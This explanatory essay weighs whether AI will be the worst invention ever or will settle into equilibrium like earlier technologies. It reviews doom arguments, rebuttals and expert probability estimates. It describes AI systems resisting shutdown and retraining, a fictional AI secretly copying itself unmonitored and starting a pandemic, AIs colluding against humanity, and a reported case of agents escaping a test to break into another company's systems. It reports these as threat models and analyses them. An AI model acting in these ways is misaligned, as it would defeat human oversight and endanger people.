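# Will AI be the worst thing ever made, or will it balance out like earlier technologies?

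## What do the two claims say, and where do they come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do mental work, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Some people think advanced AI will be the worst thing humanity has ever made. Others hold the equilibrium view, that a powerful technology disrupts society for a time and then settles into stable use in which its benefits outweigh its harms. They argue that people feared every powerful technology when it was new, and that societies learned to live with each one and ended up better off.

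The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the dispute its best-known wording. On 19 October 2016, at the launch of a Cambridge research center on the future of intelligence, he said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which. According to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, Hawking hoped for an end to disease and poverty, but feared autonomous weapons, new ways for a few people to oppress the many, economic disruption, and one day an AI with a will of its own that conflicts with ours. The phrase "worst thing" covers all these dangers, though they differ enormously in size. Hawking's sentence also leaves out a middle outcome, which the equilibrium view predicts.

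Both sides are mostly talking about future AI, which they describe with two terms. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the field's slang for the probability of catastrophe, takes a similar definition from the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky but then sets a higher bar, requiring machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, without help. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its ability, so either could come without the other. For example, cheap software of ordinary ability might transform an economy.

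In the United States, the word "superintelligence" has recently gained a second meaning, though researchers still use it in the narrower sense. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered that AI be renamed. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

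### What would make AI the worst thing ever made?

The pessimistic claim comes in three strengths, and each has to beat different competition.

In its strongest form, the prediction is that AI will end humanity. People who expect this usually start from misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. They argue that an AI far more capable than people, with goals that leave no place for them, would push them aside. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, found 14 versions of this argument among 12 speakers. No invention has ended humanity so far, so if AI did, no earlier harm would be comparable. Until then, AI can only be compared with other inventions by risk. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases might also kill nearly everyone, so AI would have to carry a larger chance of extinction than they do. Someone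 who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent thinks it will probably not happen, but can still consistently call AI the most dangerous thing people have ever built.

In a weaker version, people survive but permanently lose power to AI. This could happen without a revolt. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Researchers use the term "existential catastrophe" for both human extinction and a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been, so a lasting takeover would normally count as one. Earlier inventions moved power from some people to others. Guns helped empires conquer people who lost nearly everything, but the conquerors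 were human and their empires later fell. A permanent loss of power to machines would have no precedent. If people regained control after a generation, though, AI would rank as the worst invention only if it had more victims than the worst weapons.

The mildest version is that AI does more harm than good on the whole. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to create modern AI, said in a November 2026 interview that we might have been better off never developing it. Hinton does not accept the label "doomer", according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*, and the future Hinton described in the interview was one of mass unemployment, a huge gap between rich and poor, and a society torn apart. Nobody has to go extinct for that to be a bad bargain. (Hinton has also said that AI could destroy us, so one person can hold more than one version.)

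But a technology can do "more harm than good" without being the "worst" ever made. Cigarettes have killed many millions of people while providing only modest pleasure. To be worse, AI would have to do more net harm than cigarettes, after accounting for any benefits to medicine, science and everyday convenience. Nobody can calculate this yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found little systematic data on how common or severe AI-assisted fraud and blackmail are, although nobody doubts that they happen.

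### The equilibrium view in four parts

*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) briefly states the equilibrium view by summarizing "AI as Normal Technology," an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. On this view, new technologies normally destroy some jobs and create others. Meatpacking and coal mining were dangerous and chaotic for years before regulation caught up. Guns and armor improve in response to each other, as do locks and lockpicks, until they reach a new equilibrium, and the world survives.

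This picture contains four separate claims:

1. Harms provoke countermeasures. People who suffer from a technology, or fear it, respond with laws, defenses, better designs or new habits.
2. The countermeasures arrive in time, before the damage is beyond repair.
3. The resulting state is stable. It lasts, and ordinary shocks do not overturn it.
4. The resulting state is good for people, with benefits that outweigh the harms.

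The claim that harms provoke countermeasures is the easiest part of the argument that AI will balance out to believe. Evidence for it doesn't prove the whole argument, though people often treat it as if it did. Countermeasures can come too late. Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it* reports Hinton's comparison with thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects. Lawsuits followed, but only after the children had been born. Hinton therefore wants companies to prove to an independent agency that an AI model does more good than harm before they release it.

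Society survived the delay in dealing with thalidomide. Whether a remedy comes "in time" depends on which harm people fear. If they fear that AI will do more harm than good, a late remedy still helps because it reduces the total harm. A remedy that comes after the first failure is useless against extinction or a permanent takeover.

Stability, too, has to mean more than a lack of failures so far. An arrangement with a 1 percent chance of breaking down each year will look solid to most people most of the time, but its chance of lasting a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. An arrangement can also last without being good, as police states have for generations.

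Much of the argument about timing and stability depends on the offense-defense balance, which is the cost of attacking something relative to the cost of protecting it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the idea to military studies and defines it by the investment each side needs to win. If breaking into a computer network costs an attacker $1,000 and keeping that attacker out costs the owner $100,000, the balance favors offense. Writers use the term inconsistently. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other senses, including the extent of the damage and the difficulty of each side's task. It also notes that in war generally, the defense has historically had the advantage.

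The offense-defense balance is a ratio, and it need not be even. It can heavily favor one side and stay that way, so attackers could usually win even in a stable world. A ratio that favors defenders doesn't protect anyone by itself either, because, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out, a defender who invests nothing loses to an attacker who invests something.

### Outcomes that fit neither claim

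The pessimists and the equilibrium view could both be wrong, since AI might be a lasting good without any balancing. In an essay on the website of the venture capital firm a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen called AI quite possibly the best thing our civilization has ever created, and its spread a moral obligation. On that view, there is little harm to counteract. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a stranger possibility, an AI that nobody can control but that still improves human lives. This is one of four combinations that result from asking whether people control a very powerful AI and whether it behaves well toward them. Whether it would be a catastrophe depends on how much self-government matters apart from welfare.

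AI might also lead to a stable but bad outcome. Hawking feared that AI would help the few oppress the many, and this could last if the few used AI well enough to stay in power. Economic growth would not rule this out, because a country can grow richer while many of its people become worse off. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with industrialization and predicts short-run shocks followed by long-run growth, but it argues that bargaining power, the distribution of wages and market concentration shape the outcome more than the technology does. Or society might never settle, because new AI systems keep arriving before people have adjusted to the last ones.

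### Joy against Brown and Duguid

People had most of this argument in 2000, when AI was far weaker. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, began it with an essay in the magazine *Wired*, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building devices molecule by molecule) differ in kind from twentieth-century weapons, because an engineered germ or a self-copying robot can multiply, while a nuclear bomb explodes once. A bomb also takes rare materials and closely guarded information to build. Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough to make the germ or the robot, which would put mass destruction within reach of individuals. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, so governments could not confine the work to a few secret laboratories.

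Joy considered defense and rejected it. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines, a sort of immune system for the living world. Joy replied that such a shield might attack the living world, as an immune system attacks the body in autoimmune disease. Joy thought shields against robots or engineered organisms would come too late and have side effects at least as dangerous as the threat. Joy therefore denied that countermeasures arrive in time, and also doubted that anyone would want to live with them. The remaining option was what Joy called relinquishment, in which people would agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue certain kinds of knowledge. The precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons.

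Joy also quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy condemned his crimes but could not dismiss his reasoning on this point. The passage describes people letting machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until they depend on the machines too much to switch them off. This happens without a deliberate handover of power or a machine uprising. When Joy took such worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis said of humans merging with robots that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This is the equilibrium view in its simplest form. But people also get used to things that are bad for them, so the claim that the final state is good needs a separate argument.

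A fuller answer appeared that April in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, by John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of tunnel vision for following the technology and leaving out the people around it. They noted that enthusiasts in the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, frightened neighbors, regulators and treaties then slowed nuclear development to a crawl. Consumers and activists, they wrote, were doing the same to genetically modified food. They argued that technology and society shape each other and keep forming "new dynamic equilibriums".

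Brown and Duguid's longer reply a year later, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), gave numerical examples of simple extrapolation failing. In 1974, nuclear experts were still predicting some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but only about 100 existed by then. Two centuries before the reply, the economist Thomas Malthus had calculated that by 2000 population would grow 256-fold and food production only ninefold. Population grew sixfold, and food production kept pace. Brown and Duguid also observed that a threat can carry the means of fighting it, since the network that spreads a computer virus also spreads the cure.

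Brown and Duguid point out that a prophecy of doom can move people to prevent the doom, which makes the prophet look foolish. They conclude that if some past fears came to nothing because people acted on them, the record of false alarms gives no reason to ignore the next alarm, contrary to a popular form of optimism.

Brown and Duguid's examples support the claim that harms provoke countermeasures, but they give less support for any broader claim. The public held back nuclear power and modified crops, which are civilian products. Control of nuclear weapons failed, as Joy recounted. A 1946 plan for international oversight came to nothing, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could deliver. Brown and Duguid acknowledged that society's ties to its technologies do not guarantee a secure future, and they called for radically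 new institutions.

One part of Brown and Duguid's case has proved wrong. They believed that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old. Bengio and colleagues record that by 2025 leading AI systems were reaching gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. (Joy also misjudged things when he thought a breakthrough in molecular machines was quite likely within twenty years.) Brown and Duguid's argument that society shapes technology does not depend on robots being unable to learn, but their reassurance partly did, because they assumed that the dangerous machines were a long way off and that society had plenty of time to organize. Today's opponents of the equilibrium view dispute that assumption because they expect recursive self-improvement,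 in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Thompson, setting out their case, contrasts this with cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets.

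## Why do some people expect AI to be the worst thing ever made?

The strongest version of the claim is that AI will end humanity. The best-known case for it is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, and Soares is its president. Even Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who take the opposite side and whose critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world, wrote that the book comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom.

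The argument has four premises:

- AI will surpass people at the skills that give power.
- Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its makers want.
- Most goals give a capable agent reason to gain resources and resist correction.
- People would lose a conflict with such an agent.

The conclusion depends on all four claims, so a critic needs to refute only one. The claims concern future AI systems, not today's chatbots. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about systems that reason and plan far better than any human who has ever lived.

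### AI will surpass people at the skills that give power

Yudkowsky and Soares decline to say when superintelligence will arrive, but they are sure that somebody will build it if nobody stops the work. Companies are openly trying to build it and expect to profit. AI that does AI research could speed up their progress, and no law of physics prevents silicon minds from surpassing biological ones.

MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the same case, adds that machines have not naturally stopped improving at human ability. In the board game Go, computers took about a year to progress from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. One program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of strategy and surpassed every human player in three days. Computers also have physical advantages. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster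 than neurons fire, and a company can build a bigger machine by buying more chips, whereas the birth canal limits the size of the human brain.

Go is a convenient example, though, because a program can play itself millions of times and the rules settle who won. Nobody can practice winning over generals or running a government that way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes part of this point in *An Alien Mind* (2026), writing that current training methods generally improve skills that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. AI might therefore surpass mathematicians long before it surpasses politicians.

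Pachocki takes little comfort from this, because an AI could become very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, even if it doesn't match all of them. Based on OpenAI's internal results, he also thinks progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement.

Events since the book came out have supported this premise, at least where answers are easy to check. At the start of a story in the book, a fictional AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, which was arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics when Kraus reviewed the book in December 2025. According to CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, a September 2026 commentary by a professor in Sydney, real AI systems had recently solved one of the seven most challenging problems known in mathematics and were apparently closing in on others.

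Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who also works on nuclear risk, has a psychological explanation for why people believe in superintelligence. In a CNN report that ran as Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Lin called it seductive to program a computer and see it spring to life. People who have just done something unprecedented find it easy to imagine that progress has no limit. This may well be true of some programmers, but it doesn't show that their belief in superintelligence is wrong.

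### Training does not reliably produce the intended goals

An AI can pursue a goal without feeling anything. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces, sets traps and changes its plan when an opponent blocks it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as "wanting" to win. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long, complicated tasks in an unpredictable world must also keep returning to its goal after every setback. Companies want such systems because they are useful.

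Choosing an AI's target is difficult. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but to make a language model they set up billions of numbers and let a fairly simple procedure adjust them over trillions of words of text. Nobody can read the finished numbers and work out how the model will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted", and Pachocki, whose company makes them, uses nearly the same words.

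MIRI divides the alignment problem into outer alignment, which is picking the right goal for an AI, and inner alignment, which is getting that goal, or any chosen goal, into the AI. Stories about wishes that come true too literally are about outer alignment. MIRI thinks developers don't have that problem yet, because they can't reliably give an AI any goal they choose.

People usually explain inner alignment by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, and it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, training that rewards helpfulness might produce an AI that pursues some other goal that coincided with helpfulness during training. Its makers would see no difference until conditions changed.

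Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* rejects this view entirely. It argues that language models only predict the next item in a sequence, and that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans are conventional software, which engineers write and can inspect. This is out of date, because much of the planning now comes from the trained network. Pachocki describes models that learn to form their own chains of reasoning and that developers then train to achieve very hard objectives.

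A better objection, from Kraus, is that evolution is a poor model for AI development. AI companies can pause development, test the results and change course, which no engineer could do with evolution. They also have to sell a useful product that complies with the law.

Pachocki's essay describes the limits of methods for making AI behave well. One method is to reward an AI for behavior that fits a written set of principles. This works very well on average, but it depends on whether training covered situations like the ones the AI meets later. Another is to build on the good behavior that a model can pick up from human writing. That behavior can weaken when developers then train the model intensively on difficult tasks, because the model can learn to bend its well-meaning reasoning to permit whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned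 than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that alignment may not improve fast enough to stay ahead of intelligence.

AI might help with this research, and Kraus considers that perhaps the most important reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to discover good alignment methods by itself would already be too smart and dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell its correct proposals from its wrong ones. Kraus thinks there might be a middle range, where an AI is capable enough to have useful ideas and still safe enough to work with. OpenAI is betting on this, since its plan is to build an automated AI researcher and work through the alignment problem with it. (Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people get only one try with the first AI that could kill everyone.)

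The weaker form of the premise, that training does not reliably produce the intended values, has strong support. The chief scientist of a leading developer agrees with it. But Yudkowsky and Soares need a stronger form, because they expect an "alien mechanical mind" with no use for people. The comparison with evolution is weak evidence for that.

### Most goals favor gaining resources and resisting correction

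MIRI asks readers to imagine an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. If somebody switches the AI off or retrains it to pursue a different goal, the ball stays at the bottom, so the AI has reason to prevent both. More energy, machines and control over the area would make success more likely. None of this requires malice or a survival instinct. Researchers call the pattern instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

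Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known thought experiment, in which an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible eventually turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. Soares likewise expects people to die mostly as a side effect. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said this tends to happen when AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about us. Builders are similarly indifferent to the crabgrass on a construction site. MIRI adds that an AI might also have a motive to kill people on purpose, because they could build a second AI with different goals.

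One reply is the economic theory of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 1,000 programs or mend 100 roofs in a day, while a person can write one program or mend one roof. The AI gives up ten programs for each roof it mends, and the person gives up only one, so both gain if the AI trades the person five programs for each mended roof.

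MIRI answers that the argument from comparative advantage fails when one side would gain more by overpowering the other than by trading. After the car arrived, people turned surplus horses into glue rather than continue trading with them. The theory also doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. If an AI has a better use for farmland than growing food, a person's wages might not buy a meal. So comparative advantage offers little protection unless something such as enforceable property rights already keeps the stronger party from taking what it wants.

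The argument is weaker in its claim that most goals a superintelligence could have would leave no room for people. MIRI compares the possible goals to lottery tickets, nearly all of which lose. But training doesn't pick goals at random. It starts with human writing and rewards helpful behavior, so it may tend to produce goals that leave room for people. For example, an AI whose goals are to finish its assigned job and to stop when told has no obvious reason to seize a power station.

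MIRI would respond that an AI with goals close to ours can still be fatal, because an AI with only some of our goals may sacrifice the others. Nobody knows how close the goals must be, and Pachocki admits that the field has no satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations. An AI with badly wrong goals would probably behave as MIRI describes, but whether such an AI will exist depends on the earlier premise about training.

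### People would lose the conflict

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war against superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. MIRI suggests thinking of a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Each week would give them about 200 years to think. MIRI acknowledges that they would still have to wait for experiments, so they would not invent things 10,000 times faster. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a fictional AI called Sable secretly makes a copy of itself that nobody monitors, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a true superintelligence and builds microscopic factories that copy themselves.

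Holden Karnofsky thinks AIs no smarter than people might be able to defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He explains how there could be so many in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. Training an AI takes much more computing power than running it. If training takes an amount *C*, and running one copy for a year takes *c*, then the owner can use the same amount of computing power to run *C/c* copies for a year.

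Karnofsky uses figures from the researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate that there would be several hundred million copies, assuming that human-level AI arrives around 2036. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to fit more copies on each one. The starting number depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. If each needed ten times as much, there would still be tens of millions of skilled workers that don't need sleep.

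Karnofsky assumes that these AIs want to overthrow humanity and that they cooperate, because he is only asking who would win. His argument doesn't require superintelligence, but it still requires dangerous goals and also requires the AIs to act together.

Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among the many companies and governments that will have AI won't help if the AIs side with each other, because what matters then is how strong all AIs are compared with all humans. Kraus suggests that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent collusion on that scale. It is easier to imagine millions of copies of one model cooperating than rival systems with unrelated faults doing so.

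Karnofsky doubts that people could just unplug the machines. He expects that businesses would have put AI throughout the economy by then, and that the AIs could find human allies to rent servers for them. He expects warning signs, but notes that civil wars have those too and still break out quickly.

Critics with practical knowledge of weapons say they are harder to make than these warnings suggest. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told CNN that making a deadly virus is like building with Legos without instructions, because the order of steps, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right. Otherwise, he said, designing drugs would be very easy. He added that plans for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but attacks are rare because laws and police control the supply chains.

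Thomas Larsen, a former MIRI employee who now writes forecasts at the AI Futures Project, replied that a smart enough AI could trick a scientist into helping, since scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Soares thought it might use an automated laboratory instead. Both replies explain how an AI could get access to a laboratory, but not why its experiment would work. On the other hand, Xing's evidence comes from human chemists and biologists, and the argument is about an AI much better at biology than they are.

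Some people also worry about AI and nuclear weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, noted that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Somebody had to carry Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, into the system on a USB drive. According to Gulf News, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, reported in 2025 that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons. They warned that this could change if governments make AI part of the decision to launch. Soares fears an AI that can start from almost nothing and end up with nuclear weapons of its own, or something more advanced. He told CNN that stealing existing weapons was not the worry.

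Khlaaf argues that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible evidence could prove them wrong, and that otherwise they resemble religious arguments. This main complaint of hers applies here, because if the answer to every obstacle is that a superintelligence would think of something, no obstacle can count against the theory. Xing calls this "handwaving" and wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone bases laws on it. Even Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic over these dangers, has admitted that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey and that he needs to work on explaining them.

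The usual defense is a chess analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which MIRI quotes. An amateur playing the chess program Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win, so a forecast can be definite about the result and vague about the method. This is a good reply, but a limited one. We trust the chess forecast because people have lost to chess programs so many times, and humanity has never fought a superintelligence. Khlaaf is right that nobody can test this premise directly. The other premises are easier to test, because researchers can observe whether AI keeps overtaking human experts, whether it keeps its trained values in new situations, and whether it resists being shut down.

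The CNA commentary objects more generally that the argument confuses intelligence with power. Anyone who wanted to cover the planet in paper clip factories would need planning permission and would face lawsuits and protests. This is a good objection if the AI expands openly, but it is less convincing if the AI stays hidden or useful until it can win, as MIRI expects.

Kraus observes that every obstacle in Sable's story is also a chance for people to do better. Companies and laboratories could guard their models more closely, and cheap AI monitors could watch the more powerful systems for signs of scheming. In the story, hardly anyone tries. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI rules, and intelligence agencies blame Sable's attacks on human hackers. Kraus finds this implausible in a world where AI has become so capable. In their online supplement to the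 book, Yudkowsky and Soares counter that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". They may be right, but this is a claim about history and politics, and their knowledge of AI doesn't do much to support it.

### People could use AI to do mass harm

AI could also cause a catastrophe by obeying someone who wants to kill many people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists the main fears, which are that AI could make it much easier to design biological weapons, launch devastating cyberattacks or cripple critical infrastructure. Gulf News reports that many AI researchers think the real danger is people, groups or nations using AI against their enemies.

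This is close to what Bill Joy feared in 2000, when he wrote that knowledge alone would put mass destruction within reach of individuals. The argument requires an AI that can supply missing skills and at least one person willing to use them, but not superintelligence or strange goals. If only one person in 100 million would commit mass murder given the means, there are about 83 such people in a world of 8.3 billion. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* points out that the defender may also have to prepare for many kinds of attack, while the attacker needs only one that works.

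Xing's objection is stronger against the misuse argument than against the superintelligence argument. A person following an AI's advice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and the police can watch for all three. Human attackers also have a reason to stop short of extinction, since they would die too. The misuse argument is therefore more persuasive about disasters that kill many people than about human extinction. Such disasters would still make AI comparable to the worst weapons.

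The two routes may also combine, because an attack that a person starts might turn into something nobody planned. Pachocki expects that a very capable agent trained to do harm would probably go beyond what its operator intended and behave in more extreme ways.

### Who believes this, and at what odds?

These arguments reached a huge audience in September 2026. In his essay of September 6, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He did not give a probability of disaster.

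Two days later, Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on the early stages of model training there and at OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of what he posted, which had over 110 million views by Axios's count. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "no other human activity poses this level of danger." He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

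Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He considered the risk from present models low. Coxon likewise told CNN, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, that there was no risk of extinction right now because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart us to that degree. But he told *The Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

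In July, nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to regulate AI and slow its development, according to Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'*. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that week, wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die.

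The published odds vary enormously. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Hinton, whose own estimate is between 10 and 20 percent, told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". The numbers also measure different things, so it is a mistake to compare them as answers to the same question.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom", with no date | Axios |
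| MIRI's research leadership | Over 90% | Extinction, unless governments act soon and forcefully | MIRI |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction caused by AI | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years | Hindustan Times |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Much lower than for a nuclear holocaust | "Doom", with no date | Axios |

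These people must differ widely in how confident they are in the argument's premises. Suppose that extinction requires all four premises to be true, and that someone gives each the same probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. To reach 10 percent overall, they need to give each premise only about 56 percent, so Hubinger can seriously doubt every premise and still be alarmed. To reach 90 percent, they need to give each more than 97 percent, which leaves MIRI almost no room for doubt about any of them.

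### Company interest, science fiction and jobs

Some people doubt the motives behind the warnings. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, and Axios notes that many took Hubinger's post for a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also advises OpenAI on frontier risks, told Gulf News that the extinction arguments are unsound. He called them science fiction that appeals to a childish style of thinking, and said the leading laboratories are drawn to them because they help recruit certain kinds of people.

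The marketing theory has clear problems. Coxon had just given up his job, and he denied that it was a stunt. Pachocki asked for slowdowns that would restrain his own company. Business Today, summarizing an analysis in *MIT Technology Review*, notes that warning the public your product might cause a catastrophe is not an obvious way to sell it. MIRI, which makes the most extreme predictions, wants governments to stop the companies altogether.

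Guerrero-Saade's point about recruitment is harder to dismiss. If laboratories attract people who already believe that AI could end the world, agreement among their staff is weaker evidence than it seems. The remedy is to judge the premises separately from the people who hold them. The premises also resemble science fiction, which is embarrassing but has no bearing on whether they are true.

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, thinks people are wrong to fear that AI will exterminate humanity, and worries instead about its effect on work. In an interview with Shapira, in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, he asked what the purpose of humanity would be if people succeeded in automating everything. He called "doom" an ill-defined idea and extermination very unlikely, and said we would have to be "incredible idiots" to let technology run amok to that point. He did,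 however, sign a 2023 statement that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority.

This fear is serious, though it is one of the milder pessimistic claims. But it is less separate from the argument for extinction than Vardi suggests. An AI that could do every job would have most of the skills that give power, so anyone who expects full automation has already accepted the first premise of the extinction argument. Liron Shapira, the interviewer, pressed Vardi on this by asking how humans would compete with millions of geniuses in a data center. Vardi is confident because he expects people to be sensible enough to keep control, but the September warnings came from people who had watched the companies from the inside and doubted that they would.

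### Which premises would the equilibrium view have to defeat?

Someone who expects AI to balance out needs to refute only one premise of the loss-of-control argument, but they have to show that it is very unlikely. If each premise has a probability of 56 percent, halving one of them only lowers the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 5. To bring the risk below 1 percent, they would have to show that a single premise has a probability below 6 percent, or weaken several premises at once.

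The premise that AI will surpass people is hard to dispute, given how quickly it has overtaken them in mathematics, though its slower progress in less measurable skills might give people more time. The premise about resources mostly follows once an AI has the wrong goals. That leaves the claims about training and about who would win. The claim about training would fail only if developers could find and correct bad goals through ordinary testing and repair, before any AI is strong enough to make a mistake permanent. The claim about who would win would fail only if people and the AIs on their side remained strong enough together to stop any system that went wrong.

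Coxon himself sees some of what the equilibrium view relies on, which is that accidents prompt people to restrain a technology. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Coxon called this a warning shot and wrote that such events had made slowdown agreements between American laboratories more achievable, but he did not think they were on course to prevent a global race.

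Better training would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because an attacker wants a perfectly obedient AI. The equilibrium view holds for misuse only if developers keep dangerous abilities away from attackers, or defenders keep up with attackers for as long as the technology exists.

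## Why do others expect AI to be a great benefit, and how do experts split?

Optimists about AI make three arguments. Some say that intelligence produced past progress, so more intelligence will produce more progress. Others say that the gains could be enormous if people manage the dangers. A third group says that past alarms about technology were wrong, so this one probably is too. Only the third argument depends on the view that AI will balance out like earlier technologies.

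### Intelligence produced past progress

Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay for a16z starts with the finding from psychology that smarter people tend to do better at school and work, earn more, and live longer, healthier lives. Human intelligence also produced medicine, science and most of what separates modern people from subsistence farmers, and Andreessen credits it with raising living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. AI lets everyone use more intelligence, so he expects it to improve all these things further. He also assumes that people will stay in charge, because AI is a computer program that people own and control. If he is right, AI will not cause harm that society must later correct.

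The history of science is good evidence that intelligence can make everyone better off. The advantages smart individuals have are weaker evidence, because some of them come from beating other people to the same jobs and would disappear if everyone became smarter. Intelligence also made the hydrogen bomb possible. It helps people get what they want, which is good for others only if they want the right things.

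The main objection is to the assumption about control. Andreessen says AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But the chess program Stockfish isn't alive, and it still chooses moves that help it win. Later in the same essay, Andreessen predicts that AI will be "the control layer for everything in the world," which would give it far more power than a toaster has.

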